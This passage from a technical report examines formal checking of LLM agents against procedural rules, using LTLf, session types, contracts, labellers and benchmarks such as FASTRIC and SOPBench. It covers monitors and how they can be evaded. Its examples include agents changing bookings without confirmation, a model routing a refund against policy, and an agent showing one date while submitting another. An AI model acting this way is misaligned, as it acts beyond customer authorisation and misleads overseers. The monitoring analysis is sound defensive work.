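The agent's line contains the whole yes rule, since "send change" occurs only after "yes". If every participant keeps to their own line, the conversation follows G, so engineers can check each participant separately. The 2008 proof of this covers type-checked programs. Bocchi and colleagues extend it to participants whose code can't be type-checked, provided that each is guarded by a monitor, a program that watches the participant's messages. Neither type-checking nor a monitor constrains the customer, so the type needs an "other" branch for whatever a person might write.

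A global type can also specify an order that the participants cannot follow. If it lists a message from the customer to the agent and then one from the approver to the hotel, the approver cannot tell when the first message has arrived. Bocchi and colleagues treat two such exchanges as unordered unless another message connects them.

In *Automatic Generation of Self-Monitoring MASs from Multiparty Global Session Types in Jason*, Ancona, Drossopoulou and Mascardi write global types for software agents with plain words such as "seq" for sequence and "choice". In their example, a broker and a client exchange offers and counter-offers any number of times, and then the broker informs the client and the seller in either order. A "fork" covers both orders, whereas listing them as separate choices might make the type grow exponentially. Ancona and colleagues also reject loops that contain no message,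 such as a type T defined as a choice between T and T, because a checker searching for the next permitted message might never stop.

### What the customer owes and what the agent owes

Suppose a customer asks for a change, the agent looks up the booking and proposes a new date, and the customer closes the chat window. The trace violates the obligation to either make the change or refuse it, even though the agent did nothing wrong.

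An assume-guarantee contract separates the agent's duties from those of its environment. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) defines a contract as a triple (V, A, G), where V is a set of propositions and A and G are LTLf formulas over them. The assumption A describes what the environment must provide, and the guarantee G describes what the agent must do in return. An agent meets the contract if every trace it can produce satisfies G or violates A. In the paper's refund example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent stays within the authorised limit.

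For the booking, the assumption could be that the customer answers every proposal:

A = □(propose → ◇(yes ∨ other))

When the customer closes the window, A fails and the agent is not at fault. But the yes rule should not depend on A. If it did, the agent could propose a change and make it at once, and if the customer never replied, A would fail and the unauthorised change would not violate the contract. The airline therefore needs two contracts, one for the obligation that assumes A and one for the yes rule that assumes nothing.

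Xiao and colleagues distinguish an assumption from a trigger. A refund request that starts the agent's duty is an event within the guarantee, like the request in the airline's obligation. Starting the duty is not enough reason to put the request in A.

A program can check whether a contract is compatible, meaning that some environment could satisfy its assumption A, and whether it is consistent, meaning that some agent could meet the contract. A contract with an impossible guarantee still passes the consistency check if its assumption can fail, because an agent meets the contract on any trace where the assumption fails.

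### Rules about data

*τ-bench* also simulates a retail shop, whose agent must identify the customer before doing anything else. In LTLf, part of this rule is ¬lookup W identified. If a customer identifies herself correctly and the agent then gives her the details of someone else's order, the trace, "identified" then "lookup", still satisfies the formula, because the propositions don't record who was identified or whose order was looked up. A separate proposition for every pair of customer and order would record this, but the shop would have to extend the rule with each sale.

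Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, keep the data in the rule. Their language includes Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂), which means

for every time t: if the agent calls tool P at t and φ₁ holds, then at some earlier time t′ it called tool P′ and φ₂ holds.

The condition φ₂ can compare the two calls. For the shop, P is the order lookup and P′ is the tool that finds a user by email. φ₂ requires that the search succeeded, that the order exists, and that the user found by the search owns the order. Since the owner's name may not appear in the conversation, the rule gets it from the shop's records with a read-only function.

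To apply the rule, Kamath and colleagues translate it and the trace into first-order logic, which can express "for every" and "there is some", and pass the result to Z3, a constraint solver that searches for values that make a formula true. Z3 checks whether the trace, with the proposed call added, can continue in any way that satisfies the rule. If the only earlier event is the identification of a different customer, no later event can satisfy the rule, so the call is a violation. Because one satisfying continuation is enough, an agent that opens a file has not yet broken a rule that every opened file must later be closed.

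The same device would catch the agent that gets a yes for March 7 and enters March 8, because the rule would require an earlier yes to the same booking number and date. But Before only requires that the yes came at some earlier point. On its own, it would still count the yes after the customer says "wait, what about my bags?", so the airline would also need the rule that makes a yes lapse.

Kamath and colleagues warn against chaining Before rules. For example, an airline that wants the agent to propose a change, get a yes from the customer, and then make the change might require a yes before every change and a proposal before every yes. The second rule would also forbid a customer from answering "Yes, I'm travelling alone" before the agent has proposed anything.

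Another of the shop's rules is that refunds go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the rule in its prompt, tried to send a refund for a credit card purchase to the customer's PayPal account. The formal version of the rule accepts a refund if the payment method matches the one on the order or if its identifier contains the text "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but the second condition doesn't test whether the card exists or belongs to the customer, so the specification is precise but looser than the policy.

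Other languages can also express data conditions. In Bocchi and colleagues' cash-machine type, the server sends the balance x_b, and the client may withdraw an amount x_p only if x_p > 0 and x_b − x_p ≥ 0. Xiao and colleagues keep ordinary LTLf and put the comparison inside a proposition, such as "this field equals the stored identity of the caller" or "the agent has called this tool at most three times". That is enough when the checker can compute each comparison from the current event and a few stored values.

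### What each notation can and cannot express

Suppose the customer answers the proposal with a question about bags. The session type above lists every permitted message, and an answer about bags is not among them, so the agent can only send "hold" and propose the change again. The finite-state machine also lists every permitted action, but it ignores ordinary replies because they are outside its set of actions, so the agent can answer. The LTLf formula permits anything it doesn't forbid. A complete list suits a short, fixed procedure such as a payment, but for open conversation the writer would have to foresee every digression.

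Formulas are also easier to combine than machines. Adding the obligation to the yes rule takes one ∧. In a machine, the states "chatting" and "confirmed" would each split in two, depending on whether a request is outstanding, and ten such two-way distinctions could require 1,024 states. A manager couldn't review a machine that large, even though a program could build it.

However, state machines can express more than LTLf. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example of requiring a trace to have an even number of steps. A two-state machine can check this by switching state at each step, but no LTLf formula can express it. They propose an extension, LDLf, that can express everything these machines can and is no harder to reason about in terms of computational complexity. The difference rarely matters in practice because few office procedures depend on whether a number is even.

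| Notation | Well suited to | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state machine | Showing which actions are permitted at each point | States multiply as rules are added; separate data values need separate states |
| LTLf | Combining independent ordering rules and obligations | Propositions are only true or false; cannot count in twos |
| Session type | Dividing a protocol among several participants | The writer must list every permitted message |
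| Assume-guarantee contract | Separating the agent's failures from the environment's | Needs another notation for its two parts; a failed assumption excuses everything under it |
| Before rules with data conditions | Linking an action to the right person, order or amount | An earlier event never lapses unless another condition makes it |

All of these notations begin with events that already have labels, so none of them can determine which label "just do it" should get.

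## Translating rules and conversations into formal terms

Before a checker can return a verdict, the airline's policy must be translated into a formula or a state machine, and each conversation into events such as "customer said yes". Deciding which event a message or tool result counts as is called grounding. The checker can't test either translation. If one is wrong, the checker may apply the wrong rule, or the right rule to the wrong events, and the verdict won't show the error.

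### From a policy to a specification

A policy may run to dozens of pages, and the people who write it rarely know temporal logic, so one option is to have a language model write the specification. Cohen and Peled (2024), in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, use a series of prompts to generate the whole checker. The model translates English rules into LTL formulas about the past, builds a monitor from each formula, and validates its own output along the way. Ferrando, in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, thinks that language models excel at this kind of translation but remain error-prone.

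The best-known figure for how error-prone such translations are comes from planning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, reports that only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations into the planning language PDDL captured what the English description meant. Both numbers come from a single benchmark, which Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues built and ran in *Planetarium* (2024). The lower number is for GPT-4o without special training, and the upper is for Gemma 2 27B, an open model, after the researchers fine-tuned it on the task.

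PDDL stands for "planning domain definition language". One file lists the possible actions, with their required conditions and effects, and a second gives the starting state and the goal. In the benchmark, the model received the first file and an English description of a problem, and had to write the second file. One problem, for example, was to use a robot arm to turn two towers, containing three blocks in total, upside down.

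Zuo and colleagues applied three tests to the files. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1 percent had valid syntax, 94.4 percent described a problem that some plan could solve, and 24.8 percent described the right problem. For the last test, a program compares the model's file with a correct one. It turns both into graphs of objects and facts, adds any facts that the goal implies but does not state, and checks whether the objects can be matched so that the graphs are identical.

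The drop from 94.4 to 24.8 percent matters for the airline because the usual automatic checks resemble the two easier tests. A program can confirm that a formula is well formed and that some trace satisfies it, but a formula can pass both checks and still be the wrong one.

The 24.8 percent figure is much less useful to the airline. Many of the errors came from models adding object types, which are common in published PDDL but absent from two of the three test domains, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers disregarded this mistake. The models also date from 2024. Most importantly, the benchmark tests PDDL rather than LTLf. Its files describe where the blocks start and where they must end up, whereas the booking rule is about the order of events, so a model that is poor at writing PDDL could still be good at writing LTLf.

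For temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues describe a similar pattern but give no comparable figure. Leading models write formulas with valid syntax more than 90 percent of the time, but the formulas often miss the intended meaning, and none of the studies they reviewed shows a semantic error rate below 10 percent for open-ended tasks. Asking the user about ambiguous requirements and breaking long requirements into shorter ones both help. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of their nine main claims at the lowest level of certainty, so later studies may well produce quite different figures.

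### People misread temporal logic too

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that having a person review the formula is a sufficient safeguard. The project began when two of the researchers attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

They asked students and researchers to translate short English sentences into LTL, to translate formulas into English, and to judge whether a given trace satisfied a formula. Writing formulas was the hardest:

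| Group | Wrong when writing LTL | Wrong when reading LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

These rates probably overstate the difficulty of ordinary rules, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had exposed misunderstandings in an earlier class. The participants also had no tool to show them what their formulas meant. Even so, the researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods, misread about one formula in seven.

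The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always" (□). In the booking rule, for example, the second half of the formula, □(other → (¬change W yes)), renews the ban on changes after every customer message without a yes. Without the □, this half applies only to the first position in the trace. The formula still forbids changes until the customer first says yes, but after that the agent may change bookings for the rest of the conversation, whatever the customer writes.

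The participants worked with LTL on infinite traces. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) notes that LTLf has exactly the same syntax. A missing "always" causes the same problem on a finite trace.

### Why passing tests is not proof

Suppose the airline tests the faulty formula on the two booking conversations. In the first, the customer says yes before the change, and both formulas accept the trace. In the second, the customer never says yes, and both formulas reject the trace, so the faulty formula passes both tests.

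The two formulas differ only when the customer says yes, then writes "wait, what about my bags?", and the agent makes the change without asking again. The correct formula rejects this trace and the faulty one accepts it. A thousand test conversations would not reveal the mistake if none contained this sequence of events. Agreement on test traces is therefore evidence that a formula is right, and stronger evidence when the traces are more varied, but the formulas could still disagree on an untested trace. With only five kinds of event, there are nearly ten million possible traces of ten events, and conversations have no maximum length.

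A program can decide whether two LTLf formulas accept exactly the same traces and, if they don't, produce a trace that separates them. It cannot compare a formula with an English sentence in this way, because the sentence has no exact meaning. Zuo and colleagues and Greenman and colleagues could mark answers as wrong because they had the right answers in advance, whereas an airline that needs a translation does not yet have the right formula.

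*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by producing two formal versions of the same passage. One is a list of checks for a particular task, such as "this tool call must come after that one". The other is a world model, a set of variables and rules for when each tool may run and what it changes. A language model writes the two separately. In an example from a manual for buying office hardware, the employee wants a monitor that is already in stock, so the checks should reject any trace in which the agent creates a purchase order.

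An SMT solver, the kind of program that Kamath and colleagues use to test tool calls, then searches for traces on which the two versions disagree. It looks for traces that pass every check but break the world model, which suggests that the checks are too weak or the world model is too strict. It also looks for traces that fit the world model but fail exactly one check, which suggests that the check is too strict or the world model is too weak. The system uses these traces to revise both versions, and a person steps in only if the revisions don't resolve the conflict.

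If the traces included customer messages, the same search could expose the missing "always". If the world model also correctly represented when a yes lapses, the solver would find the conversation about the bags without anyone having to think of it first. This is the main advantage over hand-written tests. Anand and colleagues used the method to build 285 test tasks in six domains, some of them from manuals of more than 50 pages.

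They are right not to treat either version as the truth, because a language model can misread an ambiguous sentence the same way twice, in which case the solver finds no disagreement. The solver also searches only up to a chosen trace length, so it can miss disagreements that appear only in longer traces. Agreement between the two versions is therefore not proof of what the manual means, though it is much stronger evidence than a handful of passed tests.

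Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C system blocks tool calls that break a formal rule. They report that frontier models can translate natural-language policies into its specification language, and conclude that this makes the system much easier to adopt. That is plausible, since the language has a few readable constructs such as "before", but in one of their own examples the formal rule differs considerably from the policy it is based on. The shop's identification policy covers every task and allows either an email address or a name and zip code, while the formal rule restricts only the order lookup and accepts only a search by email.

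The rule is therefore both too strict and too loose. It would prevent an agent from telling a customer about her own order if she gave her name and zip code, but it would not stop the agent from starting some other task for a customer it had never identified. The example may be a shortened illustration, and other rules could fill the gap. But tests in which every customer gives an email address and asks about an order would reveal neither problem.

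### From conversations to events

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) give the grounding step its own component in TRAC, their system for checking agents against temporal rules. A "labeler" reads the inputs and outputs so far and returns the propositions that are true, and the monitor sees only those propositions. In their notation the label at step t is

L(i₁, o₁, …, iₜ, oₜ),

where each i is an input to the agent and each o is an output. The labeller takes the whole history as its argument because a message can mean different things in different places. "Yes" after a proposed change is permission, but "yes" after "Are you travelling alone?" is not.

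TemporalGuard, a 2026 system, likewise maps chat messages to propositions so that temporal rules can apply to them. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues include it in *SoK* (2026), their survey of formal methods for fact-checking. A rule that concerns only chat messages depends on the labeller for every event. The booking rule depends on it less, because the change itself is a tool call.

Tool calls are the easiest part of a conversation to label. Their format is fixed, so an ordinary program can label them deterministically. For example, the program could record "booking changed" only when the update tool runs and returns no error. If it also counted failed calls, it would report changes that never reached the database.

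The identification rule from Kamath and colleagues counts a search for a user as successful if it returns anything other than the exact text "Error: user not found". If the shop reworded that error, a failed search would count as successful. The rule would still block the lookup because it also compares the output with the owner of the order, but a rule without that comparison would allow the lookup with no sign of a problem.

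Anand and colleagues check traces that consist entirely of tool calls, so they don't have to interpret messages. But these traces can't include a customer's typed "yes". Checking the booking rule therefore requires either interpreting the customer's reply or collecting it in a form that needs no interpretation.

### Keyword tests, buttons and models

The simplest way to recognise a yes is to search for the word. Sikaroudi counts a customer message as confirmation if it contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah". The test costs almost nothing, and anyone can see why it gave a particular label. It is also easy to fool, since it accepts "Yes, but not that one" as permission. (A careless version that searched for the letters instead of the word would accept "yesterday" as well.)

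The strict test rejects "go ahead", although most people would take it as permission. An earlier version accepted "go ahead" and "proceed", and it allowed one change that the strict version would have blocked. Whether that was a mistake depends on how the policy is read, since it asks for an explicit "yes" in brackets and can support either reading. Labellers can't settle this by examining the message more closely, so the airline has to decide whether "go ahead" counts and put the decision in the specification. Even then, adding phrases to a keyword list introduces new errors, since "don't go ahead" contains "go ahead".

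Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button, for real deployments. The scaffold could show the customer "Booking 123, new date March 7, fee $50" with one button to confirm and another to cancel. A click records the booking number, date and fee, which a program can compare with the tool call. The program doesn't have to interpret replies such as "Yes, but not that one", because the customer can only confirm or cancel the change shown.

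For this to work, the scaffold must fill in the text beside the button from the agent's proposed tool call. If the agent writes that text itself, it can show March 7 and submit March 8. Buttons don't work over the telephone, and a click doesn't prove that the customer read the fee. But buttons remove the need to interpret language at the point where a mistake would do the most harm.

If a conversation has to stay in free text, a second language model can label it. Given the agent's proposal and the customer's reply, it answers a narrow question such as "Did the customer agree to this exact change?" A capable model should usually label "yes, but not that one" as a refusal, but its errors are harder to predict than those of a keyword test. It may label "just do it" as agreement for the same reason the agent treated it as agreement, and a customer could try to influence it by writing "I have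 already confirmed this".

| Customer's reply | Keyword test for "yes", "yep" or "yeah" | Button | Model as labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, go ahead" | Yes | No event until the customer clicks | Very likely yes |
| "Yes, but not that one" | Yes, wrongly | No event until the customer clicks | Probably no |
| "Go ahead" | No | No event until the customer clicks | Depends on the definition in its prompt |
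| "Just do it and stop asking" | No | No event until the customer clicks | Uncertain |

### How often labels are wrong

Measured error rates for labelling messages are much harder to find than those for translating rules. Sikaroudi offers a partial one, having read the customer message before each of the 49 booking changes that the keyword test flagged as unconfirmed in two sets of test conversations. In 47 cases, the customer had pushed back or had confirmed nothing, for example by only giving a user ID. In the other two, the customer had said "go ahead". So at most 4 percent of the flags were arguable, and accepting those two messages would have lowered the number of gpt-4.1 tasks with a violation from 13 to 12.

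This is reassuring about false alarms but not about missed violations, because the hand check did not cover messages that the test had accepted as a yes. Any reply like "yes, but not that one" would be among those messages. Sikaroudi also acknowledges that the same keyword test decided both which changes his system allowed and which counted as violations. If a message wrongly passed the test, the score would have treated the resulting change as confirmed.

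A developer can measure both kinds of error by having people label a random sample of messages, including the accepted ones, and comparing their labels with the program's. Even if the program makes no mistakes, the sample must include about 150 messages for the developer to be 95 percent confident that the program's error rate on similar messages is below 2 percent.

Even 2 percent adds up over a conversation. If a labeller is wrong on 2 percent of messages and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes at least one error in a conversation of 20 messages is

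1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33,

or about 33 percent. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. A customer who always says "go ahead" may cause the same mistake several times, so for the same average rate, the errors would fall in fewer conversations but affect those more heavily.

A wrong label also doesn't always produce a wrong verdict. Under the booking rule, only the label on the last customer message before each change affects the verdict. If the agent makes one change, only one label matters, and the chance of a wrong verdict is 2 percent. The airline's other rule, that the agent must eventually make or refuse every requested change, is more sensitive to labelling errors. The customer could make a request in any message, so an error anywhere in the conversation may change the verdict.

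When violations are rare, even a small labelling error rate can make most reported violations false. Suppose 10,000 conversations each contain one change, 100 of those changes were made without a yes, and a labeller is wrong 2 percent of the time in both directions. The labeller catches 98 of the 100 violations but also reports 198 of the 9,900 proper changes. Two thirds of the reported violations are then false, and a manager who trusted the reports would think the agent broke the rule about three times as often as it did.

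### What a verdict guarantees

A correct checker establishes whether the labelled trace satisfies the formula. To conclude that the agent obeyed the airline's policy, one also has to assume that the formula captures the policy and that the labels are right wherever they affect the result. If either assumption is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the check doesn't guarantee it.

A scaffold that blocks unconfirmed changes has the same limit. If it used the keyword test, it would always allow a change after the user replied "yes, but not that one".

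A mistake in the specification is often more dangerous than a labelling error, because it affects every conversation in which the misstated part of the rule matters. Running the checker again gives the same answer, and a long record without reported violations makes people more confident in the wrong rule, which Dantas and colleagues call false assurance. A labelling error tends to produce a puzzling verdict on a particular conversation, which someone can notice by reading that conversation.

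When a checker can stop an airline's agent mid-conversation, it needs a labeller to decide whether the customer has agreed to a booking change. If the labeller misses a real yes, the customer has to answer one more question, but if it marks some other reply as a yes, the agent can change a booking against the customer's wishes. The airline therefore has good reason to make the labeller strict and have the agent ask again after "go ahead". In a review of finished conversations, the same strictness would count some changes that customers had agreed to as violations and make the agent look worse than it was.

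## Checking recorded conversations and measuring conformance

Once a labeller has turned a finished conversation into events, checking it takes very little computation, so an airline could check a whole day's conversations overnight. Developers usually combine the verdicts into a number to compare prompts, models or months. There are several ways to do this, and two of them can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

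### Replaying a trace

To replay a trace, a program starts the specification in its initial state and feeds it the recorded events in order. For the booking rule's state machine, the program looks up each event in the table and moves to the listed state, or reports a violation if there is no entry. It stores only the current state and does one lookup per event, so a conversation with twice as many events takes about twice as long to check.

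For obligations, the program must also check after the last event whether any are outstanding, such as a requested change that the agent neither made nor refused. This is easy with a recording because its end is known, so no later event can fulfill an outstanding obligation.

A violation leaves the machine without a next state, so whoever writes the checker has to decide whether the program stops or picks a state and continues. For the booking rule, staying in "chatting" is sensible, since the customer still hasn't said yes. The choice is less clear if Jin's mathematics tutor switches to hard questions before the child asks for them. The machine could move to the hard state, or it could stay in the easy state and count every later hard question as another violation. The conversation fails either way, but the number of violations can be very different.

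### What different scores measure

Suppose the airline checks four rules, including the yes rule, in two conversations that each contain 20 events and four booking changes. In conversation A, the agent makes the first change at event 5 without a yes, then gets a yes before each of the other three. In conversation B, the agent gets a yes before the first change, but from event 15 it stops asking and makes the other three without a yes. Neither agent breaks any other rule.

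| Score | Conversation A | Conversation B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Fail | Fail |
| Share of rules kept | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Share of events before the first violation | 4/20 = 0.20 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| Share of changes with a yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

B scores far better when judged by the position of the first violation, although it contains three times as many unauthorised changes. This score makes sense when nothing after the first mistake has any value, as when a technician skips the sterilisation step and then does the rest of the procedure perfectly. It makes much less sense for a conversation with several separate requests.

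The share of rules kept depends on how the writer divides up the policy. If the airline added ten rules that agents never break, both conversations would rise from 0.75 to 13/14, or 0.93, with no change in anyone's behaviour. Weights are a partial remedy. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give each rule κ a weight w and define the score of a trace as

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

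If the yes rule had a weight of 7 and the other three rules a weight of 1 each, both conversations would score 0.3. Someone has to choose the weights, so the score partly reflects that person's opinion about which rules matter.

For a rule like the yes rule, a pass-or-fail score is the hardest to misread, and an airline should report that score to a regulator. It is too coarse for a developer, though, because if a new prompt cuts the unconfirmed changes in a conversation from four to one, the conversation still fails and the score doesn't show the improvement.

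### FASTRIC

Jin's FASTRIC experiment scores each conversation by the share of its turns that come before the first violation. The experiment uses a tutoring protocol with three states. In the first, the tutor asks the child to choose EASY or HARD. The other two, one for each level, repeat the same cycle, in which the tutor asks a question, the child answers and the tutor marks the answer. After each cycle, the child types MORE to stay at that level or CHANGE to switch.

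Each test conversation follows a 21-turn script in which the tutor takes the odd-numbered turns and the child takes the even-numbered ones. The child chooses EASY, answers "5", types "more", answers correctly, types "change", and answers a hard question wrongly. The child then types "yes" and, on the next turn, "what". Neither is a valid choice, so the tutor should repeat the options each time. Finally, the child types "change" again and answers one last question.

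Jin wrote the protocol as four prompts, each more explicit than the last. L1 describes it in a few lines. L2 adds fixed wording for marking answers and a description of what MORE and CHANGE do. L3 has separate blocks of instructions for easy and hard questions, and L4 adds explicit waits, words such as MUST, and a list of critical rules. Three models each ran 20 times with each prompt, and the 240 runs were scored by hand. The table gives the mean score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

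| Prompt | Phi4 (14.7 billion parameters) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (685 billion) | ChatGPT-5 (about 1 trillion, by Jin's figure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.59 (0.16) | 0.67 (0.16) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| L2 | 0.32 (0.27) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.63 (0.23) |
| L3 | 0.52 (0.28) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.90 (0.16) |
| L4 | 0.75 (0.36) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.39 (0.26) |

ChatGPT-5's mean score fell from 0.90 to 0.39 when the prompt became more explicit. Jin traces the drop to capital letters. The child in the script types "more", which ChatGPT-5 rejected because the L4 prompt names the command as "MORE". The first "more" comes at turn 6, so a run that goes wrong in the tutor's reply scores 6/21, or 0.29. Seventeen such runs and three perfect ones would have a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.26, which match the published figures. Other mixtures of scores could produce the same figures, but this one misunderstanding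 seems likely to account for most of the drop.

The model also may not have broken the protocol. L4 is the only prompt that requires the tutor to repeat the options after "an invalid command (not 'MORE' or 'CHANGE')". On a literal reading, "more" is invalid and the tutor did what the prompt required. Jin's state machine treats "more" as valid, so a mismatch between the prompt and the specification counted against the model in the score.

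The prompts differ in which rules they include, as well as in how explicitly they state them. L1 has no instruction for the tutor to mark the answer, and L1 to L3 have none for handling an unclear reply, yet Jin scored all the runs against the same protocol. A low score at L1 may mean only that the model didn't follow a rule that wasn't in its prompt.

Jin concludes from these results that the best level of explicitness depends on a model's capacity. The table shows that the best level varies between models, but it can't show whether size is the reason, because the three models come from different companies and only ChatGPT-5 reasoned before each reply.

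### Does the FASTRIC score measure conformance?

A tutor that fails at turn 11 scores 10/21, or 0.48. Five of those ten turns are the child's, which are scripted and so always correct.

This sounds like a serious flaw, but it changes little. Because the turns alternate, the same tutor got 5 of its own 11 turns right, or 0.45, and the two ways of counting never differ by more than 0.05. (They would differ more if the protocol gave the scripted participant several turns in a row.)

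Stopping at the first violation matters far more. In one common failure, the child typed "change" and the tutor asked "Do you want to switch to HARD?" instead of switching. An airline would want that sort of question, but here it breaks the protocol. A tutor that first does this at turn 11 scores 0.48 even if it would have handled everything else perfectly, the same score as a tutor that gives away every answer from turn 11 onwards. If the script had the child type "change" at turn 6 instead of turn 10, the tutor that asks the harmless question would drop to 0.29. The score measures how far the tutor gets through this script, so it can rank prompts tested on the same script but is little help in estimating how often a tutor would break the rules with real children.

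Jin's claim that FASTRIC is "the first formal mechanism to verify procedural conformance in multi-turn interactions" is much too broad. Process mining is the study of event logs kept by business software, and its researchers have long compared those logs with models of the intended workflow, which they call conformance checking. Elkoussy and Perez trace their rule language to DECLARE, a 2007 system that expresses workflow rules in temporal logic over finite traces. Bocchi and colleagues' session-type monitors check conversations among several participants.

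The claim is also false for language models. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a program to check the order of agents' tool calls in March 2025, eight months before Jin ran the FASTRIC tests. FASTRIC specified the protocol formally but relied on people reading transcripts to judge conformance. Jin lists this as a limitation and suggests using language models as verifiers, though they would need to be verified too. Jin's new contribution is more modest but still useful. It holds the protocol fixed, varies how a prompt expresses it, and scores the model's procedure instead of its answers.

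### τ-bench and scores for outcomes

Most tests of conversational agents don't score whether the agent follows a required procedure. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews nearly 250 sources and groups what researchers evaluate into task completion, response quality, user experience, memory, and planning and tool use. It has no separate category for keeping to a required order of steps.

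*τ-bench*, for example, scores outcomes. Its 165 tasks involve simulated customers of a retail shop or an airline. A run earns a reward of 1 if the final database is correct and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise.

The pass^k score comes from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimated chance that k runs would all succeed is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

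where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The score is the average of this over all tasks. Suppose one agent passes all eight runs of half the tasks and no run of the other half, while a second agent passes four of the eight runs of every task. Both have an average success rate of 50 percent. But pass^4 is 50 percent for the first agent and 1/70, or 1.4 percent, for the second. The airline could send the first agent's hopeless tasks to human staff. It could do nothing of the kind with the second, because any conversation might be the one that fails.

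The repeated runs don't reveal whether the agent violated the procedure. If the agent changes a booking without the customer's confirmation in all eight runs and the change is the expected one, pass^8 is still 100 percent for that task. In *τ²-Bench*, the simulated customers can also act on the shared state, so the final state doesn't necessarily show which participant made a change or whether the other agreed to it.

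### SOP-Bench

Companies write down routine work as standard operating procedures (SOPs), and two benchmarks with nearly identical names test whether agents can carry them out. Amazon's *SOP-Bench*, with a hyphen, was first published in June 2025 (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025). That version had 1,811 tasks in ten business domains. An agent that simply called tools completed 27 percent of the tasks on average, and a ReAct agent completed 48 percent.

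The current version of *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) has 2,411 tasks in twelve domains, including patient intake, aircraft inspection and dangerous goods classification. Experts in each field wrote the procedures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then polished them and generated the tools and data, which the experts checked. Some procedures deliberately include irrelevant detail and vague instructions because real procedures do.

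| Model | ReAct agent | Plain tool-calling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 72.4% | 68.2% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69.4% | 66.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.7% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7% | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.4% | Not tested |

All of these models date from 2025, so the table doesn't show what the models of late 2026 can do. Claude 4 Opus did better than the newer Claude Opus 4.5 with both agents, so upgrading the model in a working system may make it perform worse.

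Success rates also varied widely between procedures. The best combination of model and agent got every patient-intake task right, but on "know your business", a financial check on companies, the best reached only 58 percent. Irrelevant tools lowered success rates substantially. On a video-annotation procedure with 26 tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 20.8 percent of the tasks, but in 37 percent when the researchers removed the 20 tools that the procedure didn't need.

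These figures count an agent as successful if its final output matches the correct one, whatever steps it took, so despite the name they don't measure conformance. The simpler of two procedures for detecting referral abuse has three possible outcomes, so an agent that ignored the procedure and picked an outcome at random would be right a third of the time. The ReAct agent has to call at least one tool before it answers, but not necessarily the one the procedure calls for. Nandi and colleagues record every tool call, so the recordings could support a conformance check, and they invite other researchers to develop scores for the steps.

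### SOPBench

*SOPBench*, without the hyphen, does check the steps. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed it from AgentOrca, and the current version has seven customer-service domains, 167 tools and more than 900 test cases. Each procedure is written both as an English description in the agent's prompt and as code that the evaluators use to judge what the agent did, so the evaluation needs no human annotators or language-model judge.

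AgentOrca divides tool calls into service actions, which carry out the customer's request, and verification actions, which check whether the conditions for a service hold. A procedure can require a single condition, all of several, any one of several, or a chain of conditions that the agent must verify in a fixed order. For example, a customer must be at least 16 and have passed the knowledge test to schedule a driving test at the motor-vehicle office.

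The developers generate test cases by switching the conditions on and off. In one case the customer meets all of them and the agent should schedule the driving test. In others one condition fails and the agent should refuse. An agent that always does what the customer asks or always refuses will therefore fail many cases.

A case counts as passed only if the agent passes all three of these checks:

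- Every service action was permissible, meaning that its conditions held when the agent called it.
- The final database matches the one that the code version of the procedure produces.
- The required verification actions came before each service action, according to a graph of which calls depend on which.

Suppose a 17-year-old who has passed the knowledge test asks for a driving test, and the agent schedules it without looking anything up. The first check passes because she meets the conditions, and the second passes because the database contains her appointment, as it should. Only the third check fails, because the agent never confirmed that she was eligible. If she had been 15, the same behaviour would have put an illegal appointment in the database. A test that looks only at final states would catch this fault if its cases included an ineligible customer, but it would not detect it from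 the conversation with the 17-year-old.

Wrong arguments cause the opposite problem. If the agent verifies everything in the right order but books Thursday instead of Tuesday, the mistake shows up only in the database. Comparing databases doesn't catch mistaken lookups, though, because they don't change any records. Li and colleagues define the agent's trajectory as the sequence of functions it called, without their arguments. An agent that looked up the age of a different customer would therefore seem to pass all three checks, as long as the real customer was old enough. Catching that requires a rule that compares the arguments of the two calls, like the one Kamath and colleagues wrote for their shop.

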